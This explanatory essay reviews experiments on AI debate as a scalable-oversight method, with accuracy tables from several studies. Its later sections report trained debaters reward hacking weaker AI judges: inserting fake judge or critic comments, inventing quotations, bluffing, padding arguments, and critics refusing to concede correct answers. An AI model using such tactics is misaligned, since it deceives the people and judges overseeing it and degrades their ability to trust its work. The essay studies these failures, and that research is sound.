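A model's accuracy doesn't determine how often one copy of it will solve a puzzle that another copy gets wrong. In the experiment by Elasky and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 solved 60.5% of a set of abstract puzzles on its own. If it always solves the same puzzles, this will never happen. If it has a 60.5% chance of solving each puzzle, this will happen about 48% of the time.

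An honest debater must be very consistent if the opponent may choose which answers to show the judge. Suppose ten copies of the debater answer one question, and each may slip, independently of the others, by giving something other than the debater's usual answer. To keep the chance of any slip below 5%, each copy has to give the usual answer at least 99.5% of the time. If the opponent asks ten different questions, ten times each, the figure rises to about 99.95%, or one slip in 2,000 answers.

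Earlier models seem to have been sensitive to details that should not have mattered. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) found strong biases in language models that judged debates. To offset one of these biases, they had each debate judged twice, with the debaters' order swapped. But those models are old, and judging a debate is different from explaining one's own argument. A more useful test would be to ask copies of a current debater what a phrase in its own argument meant, and count how often their answers conflict.

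### Quotations that the judge can trust

Khan and colleagues ran a version of the New York experiment with language models, using questions about science fiction stories that the debaters had read but the judge had not. Software again checked each quotation and labelled it verified or unverified, and they instructed the judge to trust only verified ones. Debates had three rounds. Each argument could be up to 150 words long, or 300 for a lone adviser.

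The table shows how often judges chose the right answer out of two. The advisers argued for the wrong answer half the time.

| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

A language model that could read the story was right 92.5% of the time, so debate closed about 60% of the accuracy gap between guessing and reading the story.

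The advisers used the same quotation software, but language-model judges did little better with their help than without it, so verified quotations aren't enough by themselves. An adviser with the wrong answer can pick genuine lines that seem to support it, as the human adviser did with *The Cool War*, and no opponent is there to quote the lines that count against it.

Khan and colleagues also made the debaters more persuasive, for example by generating up to 16 versions of an argument and keeping the one most likely to convince a judge. This helped debaters with the right answer more than those with the wrong one, so the judge became more accurate. When the judge heard from only one adviser, more persuasion made the judge less accurate. These results are good evidence that telling the truth is easier than lying when the answer is in a text that both sides can quote, but weaker evidence about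 questions without such a text.

Training debaters to win seems to have a similar effect. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that a judge became more accurate as models grew more skilful by debating against themselves. The judge's accuracy showed no such trend when the models were trained as single advisers. Letting the judge hear two separate advisers closed most of the accuracy gap between a single adviser and debate, but accuracy still did not rise with the advisers' skill.

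*Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* reports an earlier training experiment in which two copies of a model based on Claude 2 each wrote one statement without seeing the other's. The judge's accuracy rose from 73.1% to 77.7% over 50 training steps, while a judge that saw only the question and the two answers stayed at about 67%. The researchers trained both judges on the correct answers, which supervisors would not have for the questions debate is meant to settle.

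Those debaters had no questions to dodge and no earlier statements to contradict, yet the judge still benefited. This result and the one for two separate advisers suggest that much of debate's benefit in these experiments comes from the judge hearing evidence for both sides. Consistency rules mostly govern the exchange that follows, and there is less evidence that the exchange helps.

Questions from the judge don't seem to add much either. In preliminary trials, Elasky and colleagues found that letting the judge ask questions between rounds had no significant effect on accuracy, and they note that Khan and colleagues found the same. But these questions are a much weaker tool than cross-examination, because the debater who answers remembers the whole debate.

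### When nothing is hidden from the judge

Hiding a story from the judge makes the task artificially hard, because without help the judge can do little more than guess. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues therefore compared nine tasks, with 128 questions each, in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024). In three tasks, a text was hidden from the judge and software checked quotations. In the other six, which included maths, logic and questions about images, the judge had the same information as the debaters. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the judges were either the same model or weaker ones.

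Judges did better with debate than with a lone adviser on every task. Compared with judging without help, debate gave a clear advantage only when a text was hidden from the judge, and a small one or none on the other tasks. Even with a hidden text, judges did worse with debate than when they could read the text themselves. Some of the large gain in the story experiments therefore comes from giving judges evidence that the experimenters had withheld.

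Kenton and colleagues also let models choose which answer to defend, as in the 2018 proposal. Judges who heard only one adviser were about equally likely to believe it whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. Adding an opponent made judges slightly less likely to accept a right answer and much less likely to accept a wrong one. Without an opponent, training would reward an adviser for repeating false claims that it believes.

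Two years later, Elasky and colleagues found larger benefits from debate when nothing was hidden from the judge, at least for some models. They used 976 programming problems and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, a test of inferring abstract rules from grids. The judge saw the problem and the proposed solution, and had to say whether the solution was right. The critic could agree with the proposer, so neither debater had to defend an answer it thought was false.

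The researchers scored judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't score well by always giving the same verdict. The last column of the table shows how many points a judge gained when it had arguments from both a critic and the proposer, rather than from the proposer alone.

| Task | Debater | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Gain from debate |
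|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

The two small changes are not statistically significant. The first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt, so the prompt's wording matters a good deal.

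In the three pairs that benefited, the share of wrong solutions that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right solutions they rejected stayed about the same. The critic gave judges something specific to check, such as an input on which a program would fail. Trusted software does not label these details as verified, as it does with quotations, so judges have to check them themselves.

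Judges in the other two pairs often didn't check. Their rate of checking anything fell by tens of percentage points once a critic joined the debate, and they treated the critic's disagreement as testimony to summarise. The critics in those pairs were also no better than the judges at telling right solutions from wrong ones, so the judges had little to gain from them. A debate can therefore fail even when it ends in a detail the judge could check, because the judge doesn't check it.

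It is uncertain which judges will benefit from debate. Elasky and colleagues first reported that the critic's advantage over the judge predicted this, but the judge's ability did not. In a rewritten version that adds a maths task, *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), they say that debate helps once the judge is above a minimum level of ability. The programming results fit the later explanation, since only the best of the three judges benefited. But five pairs are too few to choose between the explanations.

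In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, leaving out the rebuttals made no measurable difference to the judges' scores. A single critique provided almost all of the benefit and took less computation. This weakens the case for rules that compare a debater's later statements with its earlier ones, because the later statements added no measurable benefit for such rules to protect. However, the debaters were not trained for the task, and models trained to win might exploit a missing rebuttal more than untrained ones do.

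### Human judges and weaker models

Judges also differ in what they believe before the debate starts. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* studied these differences using debates between copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about ten scientific and technological topics. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate about them, and chose again. The paper extends 2025 work by Rahman and colleagues, who also grouped human and model judges by their prior beliefs.

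Human judges who read a debate improved from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). Those who questioned a lone adviser went from 51.3% to 48.8%, not a significant change. Judging from the percentages, roughly 92 people judged debates and 80 questioned an adviser. The two groups finished only 9 points apart, which could easily be chance with so few people, and the debate group had started 10 points lower. So the experiment is better evidence that people improve after reading a debate than that debate works better than a lone adviser.

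Scores didn't change significantly for most of the language-model judges. Without any instructions about what to believe, Gemini 3 Flash went from 92.9% to 96.0% and GPT-4o from 86.4% to 84.9%. But the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, which is close to chance.

The researchers then instructed some judges to hold a false general belief about the topic. With this instruction, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 13.1% before the debate to 8.1% after it, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. If debate makes a judge more attached to a false belief, that judge would also be bad at spotting contradictions, because it has to notice when the side it favours contradicts itself.

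Combining several judges' votes might compensate for one judge's mistake. When groups of people decided by simple vote, their accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, but voting did not produce a significant gain for language-model judges. Votes help less when judges make the same mistakes, and the psychology experiments suggest that many people fail to notice the same fluent but evasive answer.

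### What models learn when winning earns a reward

A debater rewarded for winning may learn tactics that an untrained model wouldn't use. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) compares debate training with ordinary reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which a model learns from an AI judge's verdicts. The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on difficult competition-style maths problems, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. They used the correct answers only to measure progress, not to train the model.

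In ordinary training, the proposer wrote a solution and the judge decided whether its final answer was right. In debate training, a critic wrote a short comment on the solution before the judge decided. The proposer and the critic were the same model with different instructions. The judge voted eight times on each solution. If six votes favoured the proposer, the proposer earned 0.75 and the critic 0.25.

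With ordinary feedback, the proposer soon learned to exploit the judge's errors (reward hacking). Its rewards kept rising while its answers got worse. It used authoritative language and inserted fake comments from the judge or a critic. The judge's explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

Debate training kept the judge reliable for much longer than ordinary feedback did. The proposer's accuracy on new problems peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% under ordinary feedback, and stayed near its peak. Training on the right answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between ordinary feedback and training on the right answers. These figures come from four debate runs, three ordinary runs and one run with the right answers. Kenton and colleagues warn that their statistics overstate how certain the results are, because repeated attempts at the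 same problem aren't independent. The stability seems more important than the two extra points, since a developer who doesn't know the right answers can't tell when accuracy has started to fall.

They also set proposers against critics from nearby stages of training, and saw no clear sign of the cycling between strategies that Barnes and colleagues feared. That is reassuring, but the original worry came from cross-examination, which their debates did not include.

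These benefits seem to depend on a critic that adapts as the proposer does. In preliminary trials, critics that didn't learn alongside the proposer did no better than ordinary feedback. Showing the judge two solutions side by side, with no critic, led to faster reward hacking.

An opponent that adapts can also learn to fool the judge. Without a word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer comments and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured longer text. Limits of 50 to 150 words prevented this but left less room to explain a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think that critics will exploit the judge unless the rules restrict them.

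They contrast their result with a concurrent experiment on easier maths problems, where the proposer's accuracy also rose but the critic learned to win with spurious criticisms and reward hacking got worse. One difference is that the starting model in that experiment could already solve most of the problems and tell right solutions from wrong ones. A rise in the proposer's accuracy therefore doesn't prove that honest argument is winning, since the debate can become less trustworthy at the same time.

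Tricks that work on a judge may also be easier to learn than mathematics. When Kenton and colleagues cut the training data to a fifth, models trained on the right answers did noticeably worse on new problems, while models trained on the judge's verdicts kept more of their reward on new problems. The researchers suggest this is because a judge makes similar errors on every question, while mathematical skills are more specific to the problem.

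### A weaker judge and the value of a reply

Kenton and colleagues repeated the training with a judge that could not reason privately and had to answer in fewer than 50 words. The critic now relied on bluffing. It invented quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem, and this easily swayed the judge.

Adding a rebuttal from the proposer made the weakest judge more reliable and raised the proposer's accuracy nearly to the level achieved with the normal judge and no rebuttal. Preliminary trials with the normal judge had found no advantage in adding one. The result with the weakest judge is the best evidence from these experiments that a reply matters, and it limits what one can conclude from the untrained debates, where rebuttals made no difference. However, the rebuttals were not carefully argued. Proposers used capital letters and accused the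 critic of misconduct.

The quotation software from the story experiments would catch an invented quotation at once, since the solution is part of the transcript. Kenton and colleagues did not use such a check. Adding one would show how much of the critic's success depended on false quotations, and would be much simpler than adding cross-examination.

### Whether these tactics are evasion

Few of the learned tactics are strictly evasive. An invented quotation is a specific lie that anyone with the text can refute. Long comments and emphatic wording exploit the judge's preferences without avoiding a claim. Some tactics come close, however. Proposers sometimes declared a problem flawed, and critics complained about its ambiguous wording, such as whether the numbers should be real or complex, instead of identifying a mathematical error. These complaints occasionally won some of the judge's votes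 but rarely a majority.

One version of the critic's instructions almost amounted to a request for evasion. Under it, a critic who could find no mistake had to avoid suggesting that the solution was correct and direct the judge to the part that deserved the most attention. Under the other version, the critic had to confirm correct solutions and treat truth as its first duty. After training, critics behaved the same way under both versions and rarely conceded. Telling debaters not to evade is therefore unlikely to work unless evasion also lowers their reward.

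Rewards could also override instructions to be dishonest. When Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to give wrong answers, it learned during training to ignore the instruction and solve the problems correctly. This was apparently an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. The test was mild, because the dishonesty was prompted rather than learned.

The scoring also gave critics little reason to be specific. In the protocol for written computations, a critic loses for attacking a correct step. Here the judge ruled on the proposer's final answer, so critics did not lose for doing that, and they could find a real mistake and still lose because the answer was right anyway. A judge who noticed a mistake might have to solve the whole problem to know whether the answer was still right, so the debate did not narrow to a single detail.

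Cross-examination might not expose a critic that has learned to attack every solution if the questions go only to other copies of the critic, because the copies will all attack the solution and won't contradict each other. Asking a copy to solve the problem from scratch might work better. The critic and proposer share the same weights, so the copy may reach the answer that the critic called wrong. Kenton and colleagues found some evidence that the critic can recognise correct solutions. It learned to judge solutions reasonably well when they used the right answers to reward it for judging correctly. It improved only slowly when the reward was for convincing the judge of the correct verdict, perhaps because the judge was too inconsistent or changed its verdict too rarely.
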